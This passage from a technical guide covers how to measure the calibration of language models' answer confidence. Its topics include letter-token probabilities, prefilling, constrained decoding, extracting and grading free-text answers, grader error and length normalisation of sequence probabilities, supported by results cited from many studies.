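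Their account also assumes that base models are well calibrated once the format is settled and that examples hardly affect the choice among the letters. The ECE results fit this but don't prove it. Examples also don't always shift probability onto the letters. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's chat models, the prompts with three examples had the largest average difference between raw and normalised ECE (0.247), which is possible only if much of the probability lay outside the letters. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) found in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that listing the options or adding a single example raises the total probability on the letters but doesn't necessarily improve accuracy.

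### Why the letter total belongs in the results

The normalised confidence does not show how likely the model is to begin its reply with one of the answer letters. If all four letter probabilities in the example were a thousand times smaller, their total would be 0.0004 and the model would almost never begin its reply with a letter, but the normalised confidence would still be 0.90.

When Cappelletti and colleagues gave MMLU questions to the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, an option letter was the most probable first token on only 9.5% of them. Picking the most probable letter anyway gave a respectable accuracy of 63.1%, which doesn't reveal that the most probable first token was usually something else.

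Guo and colleagues built an example where the normalised score is useless. Their prompt quotes a reading-comprehension question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asks how many of 100 readers who see only a short note about the text would get the question right. The permitted answers are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Three Qwen3 models nearly always began by answering the quoted question. For the smallest model, the five permitted numbers had a median total probability of about $3\times10^{-15}$. Normalising still produced a forecast for every question, but over 240 passages the forecasts had an average AUROC of 0.493, no better than chance.

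A tiny total doesn't always make the score useless, though. Guo and colleagues also examined lm-polygraph, an open-source library for estimating uncertainty. Its version of P(True) is the raw probability of the token "True". The three Qwen3 models were about to write something else, usually a letter, and "True" and "False" together had a median probability below one in ten million. These are the average AUROC values for whether the model's answer was right:

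| Score | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probability of "True" | 0.503 | 0.473 |
| "True" normalised against "False" | 0.660 | 0.860 |

Here, normalising recovered a useful signal that was absent from the raw probability. A low total probability across the answer letters therefore means that the model is unlikely to give the kind of reply being scored, but the score may still be informative. The only way to tell is to compare the scores with the correct answers.

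A model can have a high total and still be poorly calibrated. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) reports each model's total as "answer mass". On one task with 20 options, Granite-3.3-8B and Qwen3-8B both had an answer mass of 1.000, but their ECEs before any correction were 0.293 and 0.240.

That report leaves out results with an answer mass below 0.99, which removed three rows from one of its tasks. Guo and colleagues flag a prompt when the median answer mass is below 0.5. Both thresholds are conventions, so reporting the answer mass for each model and prompt is more useful, along with the share of questions on which it is low. The share is needed because an average of 0.80 could mean 0.80 on every question, or 1.00 on four fifths of the questions and nearly zero on the rest.

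Some software fills in missing values, which hides the problem. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), which uses models to simulate survey answers, requests the 20 most probable first tokens and assigns equal probabilities to all the options if none of them is a usable letter. In a calibration study with four options, this rule would record a confidence of 0.25 whether the model was undecided or about to write a sentence instead of a letter.

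### The space before the letter

Even when the model answers with a letter, the experimenter can score either of two tokens, depending on how the prompt ends. The next token is the bare letter if the prompt ends in "Answer:" followed by a space, and the letter with a space attached if the prompt ends at the colon. *Mind the Gap* (2025) writes these tokens as "X" and "_X", where the underscore stands for the space. They are separate entries in Llama 3.1's vocabulary, where "D" is number 35 and "_D" is number 423.

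Published work uses both "X" and "_X". The argument for "X" is that the same token appears in the list of options. The argument for "_X" is that a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, normally keeps the space and the letter together in "Answer: D", so this version appears more often in the model's training data.

*Mind the Gap* compares them on 15 models and the 14,042 questions of the MMLU test set, using probabilities normalised over the letters. The letter total therefore cannot explain the differences, which lie in how the models divide probability among the options. Some of the results, with ECE in percent:

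| Model | ECE, "X" | ECE, "_X" | Accuracy, "X" | Accuracy, "_X" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.58 | 0.50 | 61.47 | 63.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 4.19 | 3.77 | 67.28 | 68.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 3.91 | 4.87 | 82.31 | 82.60 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.40 | 1.74 | 56.25 | 57.95 |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 20.34 | 20.36 | 57.43 | 57.77 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 12.83 | 11.98 | 59.70 | 60.05 |
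| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.10 | 0.72 | 81.93 | 83.24 |

All 15 models were more accurate with "_X", and 12 had a lower ECE. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the ECE fell from 2.58% to 0.50%, a score that a perfectly calibrated model could easily get by chance. The most accurate model also changed, from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with "X" to Qwen 2.5 72B with "_X".

The calibration of the instruct (chat) models improved little with "_X". ECE fell slightly for two of the four, stayed at about 20% for Gemma 3 4B Instruct, and rose by almost one percentage point for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The space therefore affects how much worse calibrated a chat model appears than its base model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference in ECE between the base and chat versions is 1.6 points with "X" and 3.3 points with "_X". For Gemma 3 4B, it is 12.9 and 18.6 points. Part of this may come from the prompt, since only the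 instruct models had role markers and an instruction to reply in the form "Answer: X".

Changing the prompt in other ways didn't remove the effect of the space. These are results for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Prompt | ECE, "X" | ECE, "_X" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.58 | 0.50 |
| Letters in parentheses | 1.92 | 1.07 |
| Numbers instead of letters | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| Space before each letter in the list | 1.86 | 0.74 |
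| Options before the question | 6.82 | 2.74 |
| Options in random order, average of five | 2.98 | 0.56 |

The row for numbers works as a check because Llama's tokenizer always splits a space from the digit after it, so both versions read the same token and give identical results. Putting a space before each letter in the list makes "_X" appear among the options as well, which tests whether matching tokens matter. This reduced the ECE for "X" but not for "_X", which was still better.

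The advantage held when the prompt included five solved examples and when the questions were in Spanish, German, French, Hindi or Chinese. After step-by-step reasoning, the accuracy difference was no longer statistically significant, but the ECE was still higher with "X" (6.36%) than with "_X" (3.75%). Both values are well above those for direct answers, although the reasoning made the model more accurate.

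*Mind the Gap* recommends "_X" for all comparisons. This is a reasonable default, but the best choice depends on the tokenizer and on the text before the letter. Chat templates can remove a final space without the experimenter noticing. Guo and colleagues found this with Mistral 7B Instruct, where the token that most often ranked first at the answer position was a bare space. Printing the model's exact input and its top few next tokens reveals such errors.

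### Writing the start of the reply

If a chat model tends to open with "Sure", the experimenter can write the first words of its reply and then read the next token's probabilities. This is called prefilling. *Mind the Gap* prefills "Answer:" for its instruct models. Cappelletti and colleagues used a longer opening, "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", and tested eight chat models on 14 benchmarks.

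Prefilling raised the share of MMLU questions on which Llama 3.1 8B's most probable token was a valid letter from 9.5% to 99.3%. It also raised the model's accuracy, measured by picking the most probable letter, from 63.1% to 68.4%. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy rose from 33.9% to 72.1% with prefilling, though asking the model to answer only with an option raised it to 70.2%. The same request reduced Mistral-Nemo's accuracy from 65.1% to 58.1%, while prefilling raised it slightly to 66.0%.

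Calibration also improved. Cappelletti and colleagues tested four models on four benchmarks, and the adaptive calibration error, a variant of ECE whose bins each hold about the same number of answers, fell in all 16 cases. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, it fell from 0.206 to 0.129. They describe the improvement as consistent across all their measures, but the Brier score was slightly worse in two of the 16 cases.

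Prefilling replaces $p(\text{A} \mid x)$ with $p(\text{A} \mid x, s)$, where $s$ is the added text. In the earlier example, the model might give A 0.80 and the other letters 0.19 in total after "Answer:". The raw and normalised confidence would then be almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.81, but neither would match the original 0.36 or 0.90. The original normalised value is conditional on the model opening with a letter of its own accord, while the prefilled values are conditional on text that it might never have written. A forced "Answer:" also prevents the model from reasoning first, so if the model normally reasons, the test measures different behaviour from what users see.

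The letter total still needs checking after prefilling. With prefilling, the share of MMLU questions on which Phi-4's most probable token was a valid letter rose from 10.7% to 41.2%, which is still less than half. For Mistral-Nemo on Social IQa, a test of reasoning about social situations, the share fell from 56.5% to 53.9%.

The score can still be poor when the total is high. In Guo and colleagues' forecasting task, the opening "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the median total above one half on all nine models they tested with that prompt. The Qwen3 models' average AUROC rose from 0.493 to 0.615, but their average Brier score was 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.250 that a constant forecast of 0.5 would get.

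### Restricting the output to letters

Instead of adding text, the experimenter can use constrained decoding, which sets the probability of every token except the answer letters to zero and rescales the letters' probabilities to sum to 1. When each answer is a single token, the rescaled probability equals the normalised confidence. In the example, the model would give A a probability of 0.90 and would answer A in 90% of samples at temperature 1, so answer frequency also becomes a normalised measure.

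Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, show how far the restriction moves the model from its own distribution. Let $\alpha$ be the total probability of the permitted tokens. The restriction divides the probability $p_i$ of each permitted token by $\alpha$, giving $q_i = p_i/\alpha$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is then

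$$\sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i} = \sum_i q_i \log\frac{1}{\alpha} = \log\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

With natural logarithms, the distortion is 0.92 for the letter total of 0.40 and 7.8 for a total of 0.0004. It depends only on $\alpha$, which is another reason to record the letter total before the software applies the restriction. Leaving out a variant such as "_A" also lowers $\alpha$, even if the model was about to give a valid letter.

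Whether restricting the output hurts accuracy depends largely on when the restriction begins. In Reddy and colleagues' experiments, a 1-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of the GSM8K maths problems when a strict output format from the first token took away its reasoning, and 39.0% when it could write an unrestricted draft first. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that restricting the answer generally improves performance. This is compatible with the GSM8K result because its comparison keeps the prompt and the reasoning the same and restricts only the answer. Karmakar and Chatterjee let their models reason, added "Final answer:" and then restricted the next token to the letters. Average accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science exam questions, was 0.808, compared with 0.796 for prompts that didn't ask for reasoning.

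Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, compared letters with other ways of getting an answer and a confidence. They ran 11 open-weight models on five text-classification datasets with 3 to 151 labels, without reasoning. The averages below cover nine of the models, leaving out the two smallest Llamas:

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
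| Restricted to single-token codes such as letters | 0.667 | 0.758 | 0.256 | 0.266 |
| Restricted to the full labels | 0.723 | 0.763 | 0.223 | 0.232 |
| Stated percentage after the label | 0.722 | 0.658 | 0.212 | 0.231 |
| Ten samples at temperature 0.5 | 0.724 | 0.569 | 0.254 | 0.255 |

Using codes instead of the full labels lowered accuracy by almost six points. Models that wrote the codes freely scored about the same, 0.671, so the restriction did not cause the loss. Matching a text to one of 151 codes is probably harder than choosing among four letters, so the loss may be smaller on an ordinary quiz. Token probabilities separated right from wrong answers much better than stated confidence or sampling did, although stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE. Sampling may have done poorly partly because a temperature of 0.5 makes the samples more alike, and ten samples allow only coarse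 steps of confidence.

When labels have several tokens, a restriction applied one token at a time no longer gives the normalised probability of each label. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) notes that the exact calculation must also account for how likely the model is to complete a permitted answer after each token. Suppose the only permitted answers are "Boston" and "New York", and the model gives "Boston" and "New" 0.5 each. After "New", it gives "York" only 0.1 and "Jersey" most of the rest. The step-by-step restriction forces "York" after "New", so each city gets 0.50. Normalising the probabilities of the full answers, 0.50 and 0.05, gives Boston 0.91 and New York 0.09.

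## Finding and grading the answer in free text

If an evaluator neither restricts a chat model's output nor writes its opening words, the model will often reply in sentences. The evaluator then has to find the answer in the text, decide whether it is right, and assign it a confidence. A mistake at any of these steps changes the measured calibration, even if the model's probabilities are perfect.

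### When the first token and the written answer disagree

First-token scoring ignores everything the model writes after its first token. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often the top-ranked first letter differs from the written answer. They tested six chat models: Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, two versions of Mistral 7B Instruct, and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. They took questions from MMLU and from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew Research Center survey questions. From OpinionQA, they kept 414 questions about public issues and asked each one ten times with the options shuffled.

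The prompts had four levels of constraint:

- low: select one of the listed options;
- medium: select one and give only a single letter;
- high: select one and start the answer with a single letter;
- example: select one, with a format template that ends in "Answer: C".

On the survey, the mismatch was as high as 66.2% for Llama 2 7B and as low as 13.3% for Llama 2 70B. The high constraint gave a lower mismatch than the low constraint for every model except the newer Mistral 7B. The example template gave a higher mismatch than the high constraint for five of the six models. With that template, first-token scoring picked "C" for Llama 2 70B about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the high constraint. The model's written answers were spread more evenly, so the template had mostly changed the first token.

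On MMLU, with the medium constraint, the results were (in percent):

| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.3 | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 13.2 | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 15.1 | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 9.0 | 66.3 | 65.9 |

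The two methods gave different answers for Llama 2 7B on more than half of the questions, but their accuracies were only six points apart, because many disagreements cancel out or involve two wrong answers. The disagreements matter more in a calibration study, which pairs each confidence with a particular answer. If the first-token letter is C with a confidence of 0.80 and the model then writes A, the 0.80 gives no information about whether A is right. Grading C would match the confidence to its own answer, but users never see that answer.

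Refusals caused part of the mismatch, but a considerable share had other causes. Llama 2 7B had the highest refusal rate on the survey, 51.4%, and it also refused every MMLU question on "moral scenarios". First-token scoring still returned a letter for each of them.

*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, found an even larger gap for Gemma 7B. The model's first-token and written answers differed on 56.8% of MMLU questions, and its accuracy was 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by text. Its written answers also varied less when the options were reordered, with an entropy of 0.56, compared with 0.87 for its first-token answers. For Mistral 7B v0.2, which usually starts its response with the answer letter, the entropy was 0.52 by both methods.

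### Newer models

Later studies still find this problem, but it depends heavily on the model and the prompt. When Cappelletti and colleagues tested models without prefilling, Qwen 2 7B's most probable first token was a valid answer letter on 85.9% of MMLU questions, far more often than Llama 3.1 8B's. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Llama's most probable first token was a valid letter only 2.4% of the time, but the letter it gave the highest probability was correct 97.1% of the time.

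The mismatch between the most probable letter and the written answer can disappear with a plain prompt and a recent model. When Guo and colleagues asked three Qwen3 models questions about 240 reading passages, the two matched in every case where the researchers could parse a written answer. The same models nearly always answered the wrong question when the prompt quoted a second one, so a mismatch rate measured with one prompt may not hold for another.

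### Three ways to extract the answer

The method that needs the least compute is a pattern rule, usually a regular expression that searches for text such as "the answer is" followed by a letter. A small model trained on labelled replies can also match each reply to one of the options, or a general language model can extract or grade the answer.

Wang, Ma and colleagues compared these methods on hand-labelled survey replies from five of their six models:

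| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| String matching | 55% |
| Mistral 7B as reader, no examples | 35% |
| Mistral 7B as reader, four examples | 72% |
| Mistral 7B trained on 80 labelled replies | 96% |
| Mistral 7B trained on 1,000 labelled replies | 99% |

The accuracy of string matching ranged from 25% on replies from Llama 2 7B to 72% on those from Llama 2 13B, so the same rule can distort a comparison between two sizes of one model. The 99% comes from a test on the same survey and the same models that supplied the training replies. Wang, Hu and colleagues also ran a harder test, training on survey replies and testing on MMLU replies. Average accuracy was still about 97%, but it fell to about 88% for Llama 2 replies when the questions had extra options such as "I do not know".

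Pattern rules also differ between software packages. Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report in *xFinder* that three evaluation frameworks scored Llama 3 8B at 80.3%, 77.0% and 2.2% on GSM8K. In their tests, the best framework's rules extracted the answer correctly from 74.38% of replies, and a trained extractor with 500 million parameters did so for 93.42%.

The largest recent comparison, by Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, covers 36 chat models and 15 tasks. The prompt asked each model to finish with "Final answer:" and its answer. They compared pattern rules with a trained encoder, a small model that reads text and classifies it without writing anything. The table gives the percentage of replies on which each method's verdict agreed with the reference verdict:

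| Task type | Pattern rules | Rules, encoder if parsing fails | Encoder alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8 | 90.5 | 97.7 |
| Answers from a passage | 73.0 | 75.2 | 89.2 |
| Mathematics | 87.3 | 89.9 | 93.9 |

The reference verdicts came from another language model, which agreed with human labels on 97.5% of 3,212 checks, so a difference of a point or two between good methods is weak evidence that one is better.

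Using the encoder only when parsing fails leaves many errors uncorrected, because they happen after the rule has found an answer. For Qwen3 32B on multiple choice, rule-based grading lowered accuracy by 23.8 points. Only 0.5 points came from parsing failures, and the rest came from comparing the extracted text with the reference. For Llama 3 70B on mathematics, by contrast, parsing failures caused 29.0 of the 30.4 points lost. Gemma 3 27B almost always followed the requested format when it answered from a passage, but it still lost 28.7 points. Wordy answers that didn't match the reference text were a common cause of such losses.

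Larger general models also grade replies accurately. Qwen3 14B agreed with the reference verdicts on 98.6% of MMLU replies, slightly ahead of the encoder's 98.5%, and letting judges reason first didn't improve the verdicts. But a judge's verdict also has to be extracted from text. Guo and colleagues found that 27 of 131 judge configurations in OpenCompass, a popular evaluation package, show the judge a lettered question and then take the first "A" or "B" in its reply as the grade. If the judge starts by answering the question, that answer could be recorded as the grade.

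### Taking the probability where the answer appears

Once the evaluator has found the answer, the confidence should come from the same place in the reply:

1. Save the reply with the log-probabilities of each token and its main alternatives.
2. Extract the final answer and record where it stands in the text.
3. Find the token at that position and add up its variants, such as the letter with and without a space.
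4. Use that probability, raw or normalised over the options.
5. Check whether earlier text had already given the answer away.

Scoring a token at a fixed position works only if the model begins its responses consistently. Wang, Hu and colleagues found that Llama 2 always began with a space token and that Gemma usually began with "Answer:", so they also scored the second token for Llama and the third for Gemma. The answer letters from these later positions were slightly more robust than those from the first token, but less robust than the written answers.

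In a reply such as "The capital is Canberra, so the answer is (C)", the model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.80 and then give "C" 0.999, because naming the city almost determines the letter. The letter's probability mostly shows that the model can match a city to its label. The evaluator should score "Canberra" instead, because its probability reflects the model's uncertainty about the capital. If the city's name spans several tokens, the evaluator needs the probability of the whole sequence.

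Replies can also mention several options. Yu and colleagues take the answer that follows the reasoning, and record "no valid answer" if a reply without reasoning gives several candidates. The standard code for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, has a cruder fallback rule that takes the last standalone capital letter from A to J. This includes "I", so a reply ending in "I am not sure" could count as choosing the ninth option.

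When a model reasons before answering, the probability of its first token is useless as a measure of confidence in the answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) tested this on GSM8K with the chat version of Gemma 4 31B. On average, the model gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995. Forcing it to start with less likely tokens, down to the twentieth choice with a probability of about 0.0000003, hardly changed how often it solved the problem, so the 0.995 measures how predictable the opening is rather than how likely the answer is to be right.

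Reading the letter after the reasoning has a different problem. Let $r$ be a possible reasoning text for question $x$. The probability of answering A is an average over all such texts:

$$p(\text{A} \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(\text{A} \mid x, r)$$

One reply gives $p(\text{A} \mid x, r)$ for only one reasoning text $r$. Suppose that 70% of the reasoning texts lead to A and 30% to B, and that after each text the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the letter it argued for. The overall probability of A is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.70, but each reply gives 0.99 for its own letter. If A is correct and every question on the test follows this pattern, the ECE is about 0.29. Estimating the 0.70 requires sampling several replies.

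### Refusals and replies with no usable answer

Some replies have no answer to score. The model may refuse, name two options, or hit the length limit before it finishes. Other replies contain an answer that the extraction rule missed. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, drops these replies, while *ABCD* (2026), which tests models on MMLU-Pro, substitutes a random answer. Other studies count them as wrong.

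The choice affects every statistic. Take 1,000 four-option questions on which a model always has a confidence of 0.90. It gives a readable answer to 900 of them and gets 70% of those right, and the other 100 replies are unparseable:

| Treatment of the 100 replies | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| Wrong, confidence 0.90 | 0.630 | 0.270 | 0.306 | 0.50 |
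| Wrong, confidence 0 | 0.630 | 0.180 | 0.225 | 0.64 |
| Random letter, confidence 0.90 | 0.655 | 0.245 | 0.286 | 0.50 |

Setting the confidence to zero gives the best calibration and the best AUROC, even though the model's confidence in its actual answers carries no information. Under this rule, a model that refused every question would have an ECE of zero. Keeping the 0.90 and marking the reply wrong has the opposite fault, because it treats a formatting failure as a confident mistake.

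Dropping the replies is appropriate when a study asks how far to trust the answers a model does give, provided that the study also reports how many it dropped. Even then, the remaining questions may be easier than the full set. SLMJury's extraction succeeded on at least 99% of replies in 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, but on only 93.8% for Llama 3.1 8B on the MATH dataset, where the parser failed on complicated notation. SLMJury describes the effect on its own results as negligible. In a calibration study of that model, however, 310 missing replies out of 5,000 would leave the model's overall accuracy uncertain by up to 6.2 percentage points.

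Refusals should have their own category, because a better parser can't recover an answer the model never gave. Wang, Hu and colleagues' classifier has separate labels for "refusal", "I do not know" and "no correct answer". A response of "no correct answer" is a claim about the question, so it is reasonable to mark it wrong on a test where one of the options is correct.

### How grading errors look like miscalibration

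A grader can make two kinds of error. Let $a$ be the share of wrong answers that it marks right, and $b$ the share of right answers that it marks right. If these rates don't depend on the model's confidence, then in every bin

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a + (b - a) \times \text{true accuracy}$$

Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, use this relation to study calibration when the labels come from fallible annotators, such as doctors or crowdworkers. It applies equally to a program that grades a chat model. For a perfectly calibrated model, three imperfect graders would produce these accuracies:

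| Confidence and true accuracy | 5% of right answers marked wrong | 5% errors in both directions | 10% of wrong answers marked right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.855 | 0.860 | 0.910 |
| 0.70 | 0.665 | 0.680 | 0.730 |
| 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| 0.30 | 0.285 | 0.320 | 0.370 |

The first grader makes the model look overconfident at every confidence level, most of all at the highest. The second makes it look overconfident above 0.50 and underconfident below it, a pattern that a reader could easily mistake for a real property of the model. The third makes it look underconfident.

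With the first grader, the ECE of the perfectly calibrated model equals 5% of its accuracy, or 0.04 if it is right 80% of the time. Pattern rules can raise ECE much more. If Llama 3 70B were perfectly calibrated on mathematics, the 30.4 points it lost in Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' test would alone give it an ECE of at least 0.304.

More questions don't remove this bias, and a majority vote among several graders doesn't generally remove it either. If $a$ and $b$ are known, Hanada and Futami reverse the formula:

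$$\text{true accuracy} = \frac{\text{measured accuracy} - a}{b - a}$$

For the 0.90 bin and the first grader, this gives 0.855/0.95 = 0.90. The correction also multiplies random noise by $1/(b-a)$, so it works poorly with a bad grader.

Hanada and Futami can also estimate $a$ and $b$ without any true labels. Two graders mark the answers, which are split into a low-confidence and a high-confidence group. Measuring how often the first grader, the second grader and both of them mark an answer right in each group gives six rates. These rates uniquely determine six unknowns, the two error rates of each grader and the true accuracy of each group, if the groups differ in accuracy, each grader is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, and the graders' errors are independent among right answers and among wrong answers. Two language-model judges may well violate the last condition,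 because they can be prone to the same mistakes or rely on the same faulty reference answer.

AUROC is less sensitive to random grading errors. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) describes it as noisy but unbiased when the errors are independent of the confidence method. This holds for the ranking of methods, but the errors move AUROC values towards 0.5. For example, if a model answers 70% of questions correctly and the grader marks 5% of those correct answers wrong, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as about 0.77.

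Grading errors that depend on confidence can change the ranking of confidence methods. That paper reports a hand check of 450 replies and traces part of the problem to length. Some confidence methods give long replies a lower score, and grading by word overlap with a short reference also tends to penalise them. Confidence then appears to predict mistakes when both scores are partly measuring length. Language-model judges agreed best with the human labels, but *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) notes that a judge's verdict can change with the prompt, the model family or a repeat sample from the same judge.

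### Checking the grader by hand

A hand check can estimate both error rates for the models and questions in the study:

1. For each model and dataset, sample replies from those marked right and those marked wrong, across the range of confidence. Read all the unparseable ones if there are few enough.
2. Have two people write down the answer each reply gives and then grade it, without seeing the confidence or the automatic verdict.
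3. Let them discuss disagreements, and keep a category for replies that remain unclear.
4. Weight the results back to the full test and calculate $a$ and $b$.
5. Compare the rates at low and high confidence. If they differ, improve the grader and regrade everything, because a single correction won't work.

The weighting in step 4 can make a large difference. Suppose a grader marks 800 of 1,000 replies right and 200 wrong, and the checkers read 100 of each. They find one wrong answer among those marked right and 20 right answers among those marked wrong. The raw error rate in the sample is 10.5%, but scaling each group to its full size gives 8 + 40 = 48 errors, or 4.8%. True accuracy is 83.2%, $b$ is 792/832 = 0.952 and $a$ is 8/168 = 0.048. In Guo and colleagues' check, sorting rules agreed with human labels on 92 of 100 sampled replies, and weighting raised the agreement rate to 97.9%.

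Small samples can miss errors that matter for calibration. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a study of sources of uncertainty, a person checked 50 replies per model for each question type and agreed with the judge on 98.0% to 100% of them. Even if a check of 50 replies finds no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 6% at the 95% confidence level. With 300 right answers and an error rate near 5%, the margin is about 2.5 percentage points either way, which is wide for a study that reports ECE to three decimal places.

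## Scoring a whole answer instead of one token

When a question has no option letters, no single token states the answer. Asked for the capital of France, a model may reply with one word or with a sentence. The natural replacement for the letter's probability is the sequence probability, the product of the probabilities of all tokens in the reply. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a simple and widely used measure. Suppose that a model has only four possible replies:

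| Complete reply | Tokens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 1 | 0.55 |
| "It is Paris" | 3 | 0.25 |
| "The capital is Paris." | 5 | 0.10 |
| "Lyon" | 1 | 0.10 |

The most likely string has a probability of 0.55, but the model names Paris in 90% of its replies. If every question on a test had these same probabilities and the model's leading answer were right 90% of the time, scoring the most likely string would give an ECE of 0.35, while scoring the combined probability of all replies that name Paris would give an ECE of zero.

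Splitting an answer's probability among several wordings can even change which answer ranks first. If a model spread a probability of 0.70 evenly over five ways of saying Paris, each would get 0.14, and a single "Lyon" with 0.30 would be the most likely string. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) compares this to adding a synonym of one option to a multiple-choice test. A sensible model would give the two synonyms equal probability, so each would get less than the original option had alone.

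Length also lowers the sequence probability. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a reply of 5 tokens has a sequence probability of 0.77, one of 20 tokens has 0.36, and one of 100 tokens has 0.006. This drop doesn't depend on whether the reply is right, which is why *Confidence over Time* (2026) calls the measure unsuitable for long reasoning. A low sequence probability can mean that the model is uncertain about the answer, that it could have phrased the answer in many other ways, or that the reply is long.

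### Dividing out the length

The usual remedy is length normalisation, which takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens, the score is

$$s(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)^{1/n} = \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Bigr)$$

With this formula, the 5-token and 100-token replies above both score 0.95. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces models' knowledge back to their training data, still uses it to measure how strongly a model favours an answer.

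The result isn't a probability, even though it lies between 0 and 1. The four replies about France score 0.55, 0.63, 0.63 and 0.10. The three that name Paris sum to 1.81, but no event can have a probability above 1. The order has also changed. "The capital is Paris." now scores slightly higher than "It is Paris" and well above "Paris", although the model produces "Paris" more than five times as often as "The capital is Paris."

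Dividing all four scores by 1.91 would make them sum to 1, but they still wouldn't be the model's probabilities, because predictable words would still inflate them. Suppose a model gives a name a probability of 0.20. As a one-word reply, the name scores 0.20. If the same name, with the same probability, ends a sentence whose first five tokens were almost certain, the sentence scores $0.20^{1/6} = 0.76$, even though the name is no more likely to be right. This happens because length corrections typically treat all tokens as equally informative, an assumption that *LBR* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, points out.

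Length normalisation can be used to rank answers, since ranking doesn't require the scores to match real odds. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025) describes using it to pick one of several candidate programs, and notes that the score reflects only how likely the model is to generate a sequence. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) recommends raw probabilities for short answers and normalised ones for long answers, where the raw values become tiny, but notes that the normalised value is no longer the probability that the model samples the response.

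A researcher who needs a probability can fit one to the scores using graded answers. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) passes each model's raw confidence $p$ through a function fitted on a small validation set:

$$\tilde{c} = \sigma\bigl(a \ln p - b \ln(1-p) + c\bigr)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the fitted parameters. The output can be read as the chance that an answer is right, for questions like those in the validation set. But it reflects both the model and the fitted function, so it can't show that the model was calibrated before the fit.

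Just stretching the scores to fill the range from 0 to 1 doesn't have the same effect. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* does this with min-max normalisation, which assigns 1 to the highest score in a set and 0 to the lowest, so one answer would get a confidence of 1 even if every answer in the set were wrong.

### How length affects real scores

*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) tested both scores on text classification, where the possible answers are a fixed list of labels such as "Health" or "Business & Finance". With raw sequence probability, Llama 3.1 8B heavily over-predicted short labels. Length normalisation spread the predictions more evenly over label lengths but favoured labels with predictable endings. Once the model has written "Business &", the word "Finance" is nearly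 certain, which raises the label's average.

An extreme example shows how length normalisation can favour a wrong answer. Llama 3.1 8B had to classify the sentiment of "This product has completely changed my life for the better!" The options were five ordinary labels and the opening of Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*. By raw probability, the model chose "positive" (0.86) over the correct "very positive" (0.13), and the Dickens passage got about $10^{-14}$. After length normalisation, with the scores rescaled to sum to 1, the passage scored highest at 0.41, because the model has learned the text so well that most of its tokens are easy to predict.

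Normalising sometimes helped and sometimes hurt on ordinary tasks. The table gives F1, a measure of classification accuracy that counts every class equally, for raw scores and then normalised scores. The classification figures are averages over eight datasets. The quiz figures cover three datasets, where the prompt left out the answer options and each option's full text was scored.

| Model | Classification, five examples | Classification, no examples | Quiz answers |
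|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.2 → 54.7 | 30.6 → 24.9 | 43.9 → 47.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.7 → 48.7 | 26.0 → 16.8 | 44.5 → 47.6 |
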